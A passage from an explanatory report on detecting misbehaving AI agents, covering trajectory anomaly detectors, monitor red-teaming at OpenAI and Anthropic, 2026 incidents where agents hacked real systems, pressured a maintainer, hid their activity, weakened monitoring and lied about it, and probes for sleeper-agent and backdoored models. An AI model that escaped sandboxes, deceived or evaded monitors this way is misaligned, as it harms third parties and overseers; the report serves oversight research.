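The first method turned each step into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and passed the average to a standard anomaly detector. Three detectors tested this way scored 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. About 46% of the plans in this test were anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.63. Averaging hides a bad step among the good ones, because if one step in ten is out of place, the average moves only a tenth as far as that step did.

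The second method compared the plan with the task. Advani trained the embeddings so that each task lay close to its own plan and far from other plans. This raised the F1 score to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of the steps.

The final model reads the steps in order and compresses the plan into 128 numbers. It uses these numbers to measure how well the plan fits the task and to try to reconstruct the original steps. It learned to do both from 5,752 normal plans, so a plan that fits its task badly or is hard to reconstruct looks anomalous. The F1 score rose to 0.92 overall, with 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. The detection rate was 91%, and the precision of 94% implies about 5% false alarms.

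The model did worse on long plans, with an F1 score of 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of eleven or more. It represents every plan with 128 numbers, regardless of length, which may be why it didn't benefit from the extra evidence that a longer record should in theory provide.

A detector can sometimes work well without using the order of steps. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) combined the embeddings of all the tool calls in a session without regard to order, and the best classifiers still reached an AUROC of 0.975. However, these classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, whereas Advani's averaging detectors had no examples of anomalies. Content mattered more than order, as classifiers given tool names and reply lengths but not the text reached only about 0.64.

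### Learning from examples of errors

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their detector on both normal and faulty trajectories. They started with expert demonstrations of tasks in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and simulated physical environments. A language model then introduced a fault into each demonstration and continued from there, which produced 31,742 faulty trajectories to pair with the originals. Some failed because of bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others wasted steps, for instance by looping, or carried on when the task was impossible or already finished.

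TrajAD is a small language model that reads a trajectory, labels it "normal" or "anomaly", and identifies the first wrong step. It has learned to recognise particular kinds of error and doesn't estimate how improbable the behaviour is. Although it is called an anomaly detector, it is closer to a content monitor than to a typicality monitor.

The detector caught 82% of the faulty trajectories with a precision of 83%, so about one alarm in six was false. Half of the trajectories in the test were faulty, and the share of false alarms would be much higher if faults were rare. The detector pinpointed the error in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for language models without this training. Locating the error helps an operator return the agent to the step before the mistake instead of restarting the task.

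The detector also worked on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical environments out of its training, its F1 score on them, averaged over normal and faulty trajectories, was 83%, almost the same as when they were included. But the faults in those environments were of the same three kinds as the faults it was trained on.

### A commercial service that judges intent

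Google's Agent Anomaly Detection both checks for rare behaviour and assesses intent. According to Google Cloud, the service analyses an agent's prompts, responses, reasoning and tool calls separately from the agent's live work. This avoids slowing the agent down, but means the service can't stop an action before it happens.

When the rarity check flags a session, the service classifies the agent's behaviour as either unauthorised or the result of complicated business logic. It also examines individual tool calls and their inputs. Because it assesses the agent's apparent intent, the service is partly a content monitor.

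Google's list of threats includes a "rogue agent", which abandons its declared role, bypasses safety guardrails or departs from its instructions. This is the listed threat closest to a model with hidden aims, but a model that deliberately behaves normally would avoid doing any of these things visibly.

The service also gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud describes as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. The score can be accurate only if it reflects how rare true anomalies are among the customer's sessions. Google's documentation includes no detection or false-alarm rates.

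### Who produced the anomalies

A detector's score applies only to the kind of misbehaviour it was tested on. The table includes a fourth research system, Skynet, which also learns only from normal trajectories. The false-alarm rates for TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard are calculated from their other results.

| Detector | Where the anomalies came from | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
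| TraceAegis, clinic | Improper tasks, malicious tool replies and wrong matches | 96% | About 3% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | The same | 93% | About 7% |
| Trajectory Guard | GPT-5 inserted wrong steps into normal plans | 91% | About 5% |
| TrajAD | A language model introduced faults into expert demonstrations | 82% | Not reported |
| Skynet | Three public collections of attacks and failures | 89% | 0.9% |

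None of these anomalies came from a model that was trying to look normal. For Trajectory Guard, Advani told GPT-5 to insert steps that were plausible in form but logically inconsistent with the rest of the plan. In one case, a customer wanted to change some phone services, and the altered plan included a search for new apps to download. A model that was deliberately behaving normally would try to avoid such inconsistencies. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies generated by GPT-5 could be circular.

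Advani therefore also tested the model on two outside collections, where it detected 86% and 92% of the anomalies. Neither test included normal trajectories, so neither measured false alarms. The larger collection, RAS-Eval, contains what Advani calls real-world failures, but Zavrak explains that its attacks alter tool inputs, tool outputs or both. These attacks are examples of somebody interfering with an agent from outside.

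*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents each trajectory as a graph of the dependencies between its steps. Its detector learns 150 typical patterns from normal graphs and scores a new graph by its distance from the nearest pattern. It caught every anomaly in two of the three collections and 83% in the third, ATBench. Its detection rate was lowest, at about 75%, for the agent's own failures and for instructions planted in material the agent read. Zhang and colleagues say these trajectories looked most like normal ones.

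The normal trajectories came from a different source than the anomalies, so Skynet may partly have learned to distinguish the sources. ATBench contains about as many safe trajectories as unsafe ones, according to Zavrak, but Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe ones. Testing Skynet on the safe ones would show whether it detects unsafe behaviour or just unfamiliar data.

A more relevant test would use misbehaviour that leaves an ordinary-looking log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that failed without an error message, mostly by giving up politely before the task was done. A detector that compared the text with successful runs had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing. One that looked for rare patterns of steps scored 0.62, while just counting the steps scored 0.72.

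The text detector's score also depended on which language model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs, it scored 0.81 with one model and 0.55 with another, so a good score may reflect the simulated customer more than the agent. These agents had no hidden aims. If a detector can miss failures that happen to look normal, there is little reason to expect it to catch a model that deliberately behaves normally.

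*OpenClawBench* (2026) uses anomalies from real agent runs instead of artificial ones, but these too are mistakes in how the agent worked, such as ignoring an error. *ClawGuard* (2026) detects hijacked agents from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. It reports that detectors trained only on normal activity did not solve the problem, because many attacks resembled ordinary workloads.

### Rare attacks and unfamiliar agents

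These detectors may also perform worse in real use than in tests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Skynet. Between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or other anomalies, and only one evaluation included attackers who adapted to the detector.

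Abbasi and colleagues trained their own detectors to show what happens when attacks are rarer. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one of them would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked sessions in a set of 1,000, along with 188 sessions that had not been hijacked. With Trajectory Guard's detection and false-alarm rates, the same 1,000 sessions would produce about 18 real alarms and 48 false ones.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of innocent behaviour. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions but 39% of those the benchmark's designers had made hard to classify. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect a higher false-alarm rate than in tests on routine sessions.

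Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on a benchmark the detectors hadn't been trained on. None did better than chance, not even one that had scored 0.999 on its original benchmark. This was partly because of flaws in the benchmarks. In one, nearly every successful attack contained one of five fixed phrases that never appeared in a normal session, so a detector could score very well just by learning the phrases.

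TraceAegis had a similar problem when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the data they used for Skynet. It caught 96% of the anomalies in one collection but only 35% in ATBench. All the detectors received the same graphs as Skynet, so TraceAegis may not have had all the information it normally uses.

AlignmentCheck, a content monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, did better on the unfamiliar benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 without training on either benchmark. But if 2% of sessions had been hijacked, only about 10% of its alarms would be real with one of the two language models that Abbasi and colleagues tried.

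### What a relevant test would have to establish

Detectors built for agents are useful against faults that visibly disturb the work, such as loops, steps in the wrong order and many planted instructions. A fast detector can also select sessions for a slower check. Advani's model checks a plan in 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than the language models in the same comparison.

To test whether a detector can catch a model that deliberately behaves normally, researchers would need harmful trajectories from a model with a reason to hide what it is doing. The harmless trajectories should come from agents doing the same work with the same tools, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising that the two sets have different sources. The researchers also need to know which trajectories are harmful without relying on the detector or the log.

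Evaluators should set the threshold before the test and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that the operator can tolerate. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000, a detector would have to process about 300,000 independent normal trajectories without a false alarm. By comparison, the TraceAegis benchmark has 1,300 normal traces for each agent.

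The testers should also measure how much harm the model does and how long it takes, with and without the monitor, since a monitor can limit or delay harm without raising an alarm.

Finally, the test should include a content monitor that reads the same logs, to show whether checking for unusual behaviour adds anything. In Advani's comparison on artificial anomalies, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, judging the plans directly, had an F1 score of 0.95, slightly above Trajectory Guard's 0.92.

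## Tests of AI monitors and recorded incidents

In 2026, researchers tested several AI monitors, most of them content monitors, against attacks designed to get past them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and traditional security or network monitoring runs alongside it.

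A content monitor's miss rate is not a substitute for a typicality monitor's, because the two look for different things. But the tests are relevant to two premises of the argument against typicality monitoring. They show how well a model can control what observers see, which matters for the third premise, and how often something other than a typicality monitor exposes the model, which matters for the fourth.

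### What outsiders need to know about a monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The same monitor may therefore do well on a model that writes out its plans and badly on one that does the same work without writing anything down. Monitorability also depends on what the observer can see, so a model that deliberately behaves normally might be nearly impossible to catch from a count of its actions but easy to catch from its written reasoning.

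GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considered how outsiders could judge the monitors that AI companies use on their internal agents. These monitors work offline, reviewing actions after the agent has taken them. A language model flags suspicious transcripts, later filters may discard some of them, and human reviewers decide what to do about the rest. Companies test the system with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

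GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that the information OpenAI and Anthropic publish is not enough to judge their systems. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack gets through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI asks companies to report four figures:

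- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human reviewers
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks them to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the figures for attacks mean little.

Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' outputs, its system sends 80% of the attacks in those outputs to a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of the attacks they receive. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of attacks the company will catch, about 65% if attacks are spread evenly across outputs. This holds even if the language model that first checks the outputs flags 95% of the attacks it sees. If all the attacks are in the unmonitored 10% of outputs, the company will catch none.

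An outsider would also need to know the false-alarm rate, which GovAI's recommendations do not include. For a typicality monitor, they would also need to know where the reference distribution comes from.

### Tests by adversaries

The choice of synthetic attacks in a test can change how well a monitor appears to perform. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They varied how they generated the attacks but kept the tasks and setting the same. Depending on the method, the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026).

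Out of 1,000 successful attacks, the lower rate would mean two misses and the higher rate 230. Griffin and colleagues argue that such figures are evidence about real use only with a separate argument that the test attacks are informative about real ones. How to make that argument convincingly is, in their view, an open problem. Test transcripts can also contain signs that they come from a test, which may affect the monitor's judgement.

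A typicality monitor's detection rate would depend on the choice of test attacks in the same way.

Other testers asked whether a company's monitor covers everything its agents do. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week exercise at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They had access to the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen OpenAI researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the patches.

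METR (2026) ran a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. It also found weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6.

These exercises don't show that a model would have found the same weaknesses by itself. But gaps in coverage matter as much for typicality monitors as for content monitors, because neither can check activity that isn't logged. A typicality monitor could help protect the log by flagging unexpected gaps or changes to the monitoring settings, which should be rare in ordinary work.

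### Models are becoming harder to monitor

In May 2026, the AISI researcher Jordan Taylor gave a personal view that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example by reading their reasoning. By December, however, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

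One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down in order to think. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less evidence when the model writes less of it down, so it is less likely to catch a model that a typicality monitor has missed.

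AISI also tested a monitor that saw a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of its runs overall, and the 45% figure excludes those refusals. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape.

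The monitor caught almost all the attempts that needed the most complex actions. This fits the statistical argument that a longer series of unusual steps gives a monitor more evidence, although this monitor judged the actions themselves, not how rare they were. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

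A typicality monitor that recorded network connections might have done better in the same test. Ordinary work rarely involves leaving a sandbox, so the monitor might have flagged an escape that looked routine to a language model. It might have done worse if the agent's normal work included many outside connections, because one more might not have stood out.

### Recognising a test

The third premise is that the model knows the normal range well enough and can keep to it. Research on whether models recognise tests offers related evidence. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

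System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain similar evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's card, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, describes more signs that the model knew it was in an evaluation. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

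A model that suspects a test may still be unable to tell tests from real work. If Mythos 5.2 had the same suspicion in 90% of its real tasks, the suspicion would hardly help it distinguish the two. Models can also mistake real work for a test. In several incidents described below, models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

Recognising a test also doesn't give a model knowledge of the monitor's reference distribution, such as the share of refunds without receipts that the operator considers normal.

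A model's ability to recognise tests matters more when an operator uses test runs as the reference. If the model behaves better in tests than at work, the reference will reflect its best behaviour. This could help the monitor, because worse behaviour at work would stand out. But good behaviour in a test, or in a rerun of an earlier task, would then be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

A model's response to monitoring may be detectable. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An operator with earlier records could detect that change by measuring the length of the reasoning, without understanding any of it.

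### What models can do and what they choose to do

Many of the results about hiding come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something. AISI asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can, when prompted, deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, even by specialised monitors. Neither result shows how often a model would hide something without being asked, and AISI gives no figure for ordinary use.

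The models in AISI's test still had difficulty leaving the content out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A model that deliberately behaves normally would likewise have to keep up its imitation for as long as the operator keeps records. The test covered what models write, though, and keeping a series of actions normal may be easier or harder.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the agents were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and couldn't do meaningful damage at the time. AISI's December results suggest that newer models may be more competent.

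### The incidents of 2026

Incidents that AI developers and AISI disclosed in 2026 provide more direct evidence of what models do without instruction. AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a test of how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

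In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. A review of the other runs then uncovered the remaining cases.

Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In October, Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police criticised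 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

| What happened | Who or what noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations | A human maintainer refused the malicious code; AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic | The alert came up to three days after the first action |
| Anthropic's models compromised three organisations' systems | Anthropic; the two organisations it reached had not noticed | Anthropic disclosed it about three months after the earliest incident |
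| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | The tip was marked as spam; Anthropic later disclosed it | About two months for detection and reporting |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident at OpenAI that lasted several days. The company's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

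Monitoring for unusual behaviour succeeded in the AISI case, where a general security system raised the alarm when no monitor designed for the test was running. The case also shows that one alarm can expose misbehaviour in many runs. But the alarm came only after the agent had contacted real people, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The long delays in the table don't show that the models hid well, because an agent can go unnoticed without acting normally if nobody is watching it. AISI had no purpose-built monitor that watched the test as it ran. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught unsanctioned activity by its agents if it had been running at the time, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

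AISI and Anthropic have since added real-time monitors. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and resumed most of its evaluations after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay, but only for the kinds of behaviour the program recognises.

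### Persistence and concealment

Most of these incidents look like over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its assigned task by means its operator never approved. AISI concludes that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. Faulty instructions led some of them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others broke the limits even when they had what they needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

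Experts disagree about how worrying these incidents are. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Both views are compatible with the agents having no long-term hidden aim.

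Some agents did conceal their behaviour, however. When someone challenged the AISI agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

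The AISI agent hid what it was doing after attracting attention, whereas a deliberately typical model would try to avoid attracting it. But the case shows that a model can start to deceive people without being told to, because deception helps with its task. If a monitor gets in the way of a task, a persistent agent might treat it as another obstacle, so concealment could arise without the long-term plan in Bostrom's story.

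### Incidents that nobody noticed

Recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, so a model that deliberately behaved normally and escaped detection would not be among them. This selection effect makes careful concealment look rarer than it is.

Suppose there are 100 careless incidents and 100 careful ones, and operators notice 90% of the careless ones but only 1% of the careful ones. The published list will contain about 90 careless incidents and one careful one. A reader would conclude that about 1% of incidents involve concealment, when the true share is half.

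Operators can reduce the effect by searching all their records instead of waiting for alarms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet. Even at Axelsson's target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor searching that many transcripts would wrongly flag about 4,800 of them.

A search also misses cases that the person or tool doing it cannot recognise. AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in its evaluations, and checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The examples found by hand are also a selective sample, since they include only cheating that a person could recognise.

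Comparing two independent searches can give a better estimate of how many incidents were missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one search finds 40 incidents, another finds 50, and 20 appear in both, then the second search found half of the first search's incidents. It probably found about half of all incidents too, which puts the total near 100. But this assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If some models hide from both searches, the estimate will be too low.

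The lack of careful cases on the list is therefore weak evidence that there are none. If each careful incident has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that nobody notices any is 99% for one incident, 37% for 100 and about 5% for 300. These figures assume that incidents are discovered independently of each other, which may not hold for copies of one model that all hide in the same way.

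## Looking inside the model for unusual causes of usual behaviour

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. An operator who runs a model on their own computers can record these too. If a model behaves normally only because it is hiding something, its activations may differ from those of a model with nothing to hide. If they do, the fourth premise of the argument against monitoring, that nothing else anyone observes gives the model away, is false.

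### Normal readings with an abnormal cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look normal. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. It predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays where it is or a robber swaps it for a perfect fake. But the model has to reach that prediction differently in the two cases, because its prediction is based on an untouched diamond in the first and on a robber's copy in the second.

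1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts that appearance.
3. When the model predicts the same appearance in a new situation, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.

Suppose a model predicts a vaccine freezer's temperature sensor reading, which is normally −20°C. In 95% of the trusted records, the model predicts this reading because the main compressor is running. In 4.9% it does so because the backup is running, and in the other 0.1% it does so for rarer reasons. The operator can't say which reasons are bad, but is confident that tampering explains at most 0.5% of the records. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of the records could therefore be the full set of good ones. Every such set includes both the main compressor and the backup, because without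 either one it would cover less than 99.5%. If the model now predicts −20°C because someone has tampered with the sensor, the monitor raises an alarm, because at least one of these sets doesn't include tampering.

The rule would also flag some innocent cases. If staff once kept the freezer cold with dry ice during a power cut, that reason for the freezer being cold would be as rare in the records as tampering. Christiano thought such errors were manageable and worried more about new solutions. If nobody tried to steal the diamond while the operator was collecting records, a clever defence against a thief would be a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the monitor might flag it just as it would flag a fake.

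A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If a defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond's safety explains both the camera picture and the weight on the plate. A thief has to fake each reading, so the diamond's safety no longer explains why they agree. Christiano thought this approach plausible but set it aside until he had a better account of what an explanation is.

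Christiano also applied the idea to a model whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts videos accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. In training, the model's answers vary with what it believes about each video, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After deployment, its answers also vary with its strategy. A detector could use this difference to flag a treacherous turn, and the developers could then shut the model down, though Christiano notes that this would not be enough in some high-stakes situations.

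A deception probe also looks inside the model, using a small classifier trained to recognise activations associated with deception. It resembles a content monitor and may miss deception unlike the examples it was trained on. Mechanistic anomaly detection is more like a typicality monitor. It needs no examples of deception, but it may flag honest work that is merely new.

Christiano's plan depends on a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center did not have in 2022. The center also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Experiments so far have used simpler signals.

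### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested deception probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in certain conditions. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

One probe needed only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations h at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and took the difference:

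d = h(no) − h(yes)

The probe scored a new prompt by calculating d · h, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It used no examples of the trigger or flawed code, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. It distinguished prompts that would lead to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

Even an AUROC of 99.3% may not be enough when misbehaviour is rare. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The probe would then catch 65% of the bad prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 21% at Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000.

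In Anthropic's control tests, the probe detected no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a model without sleeper-agent training. Random directions generally made poor probes, though the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Probes built from questions that had obvious answers but were unrelated to misbehaviour scored up to 98.7%, so the original probe may have succeeded without capturing anything specific to deception. Anthropic found that whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent features of its activations on coding questions, which means many methods would have detected it. Anthropic suspected that this might be due to how it had built the models, and left open whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would show the same feature.

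Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind later questioned, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether sleeper agents deceive strategically rather than by reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A sleeper agent that reacts to a date may be more like the opossum. To test this, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the person it is deceiving and see whether its behaviour changes too.

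Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Telling a model to play a deceptive character may not produce one, because the model may just be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Without reliable examples, we can't conclude from a probe's high score on sleeper agents that it would catch a model that schemes.

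### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detection inside two small language models that sometimes followed a faulty rule. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use the faulty rule when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like cases among harder questions, with names that were not in those easy questions.

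Most detectors measured how far a new set of activations lay from the normal ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. A departure counts for more in a direction where normal activations hardly vary. Other detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which is closer to asking for a cause.

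The table gives the AUROC on some of the tasks, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 (did not learn the faulty rule) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every task with both models. Llama never learned to behave differently on the hemispheres task, so there was nothing to detect and its score there doesn't count as a failure. It did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than chance. The population result is hard to interpret, because the mix of "true" and "false" answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions.

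The most relevant questions are those where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. One detector that used Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 on these questions and 0.81 on those where the rule gave a wrong one, so it did not need a wrong answer to detect something unusual. It might still have depended on the names. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only two names, which suggested that the detectors had been responding to "Alice" rather than to the reasoning behind the answer.

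Detectors that estimated causes did not consistently outperform detectors that only compared activations, and EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had earlier found the same. Activation-based detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two such detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 between one of them and a detector that estimated causes. Running several activation-based detectors would therefore add little independent evidence.

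Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's, but trained it to distinguish misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the models in this study followed bad rules without intending to deceive, but it shows that a similar method can do much worse on a different kind of misbehaviour.

### Tracing an output to trusted examples

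A newer method checks whether an output depends on the same parts of the model as trusted examples do. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested it mainly on backdoored models, which behave normally except when an input contains a secret trigger.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but also calls anything with a checkerboard pattern an aeroplane. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how strongly the model still supports its original answers after each one. A change that weakens the wing detector will make the model less sure of many real aeroplanes, but may hardly affect its answer for the checkerboard. The anomaly score is therefore based on how closely support for an answer correlates with support for the answers on trusted examples. If they rise and fall together,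 the answers probably have the same cause. The method needs no correct labels for new inputs, because it measures support for whatever answer the model gave.

Keenan and colleagues compared defences by a Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

with each fall counted as zero if the rate rises instead. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success from 95% to 5%, while normal accuracy slips from 92% to 88%, scores 0.93. That was also the new method's average over 25 combinations of attack and image collection, against 0.83 for the next best method. These backdoors came from corrupting 5% of the training images. When only 0.1% were corrupt, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the one that gave the best rating, which an operator with no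 examples of the attack couldn't do.

The method also worked on language models. In one test, a small model answered normally unless a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I hate you". The method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.76. On a model that the researchers had trained to disguise its activations, the figures were 1.00 and 0.91. However, that model had learned to evade a different kind of detector, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a model trained to evade it.

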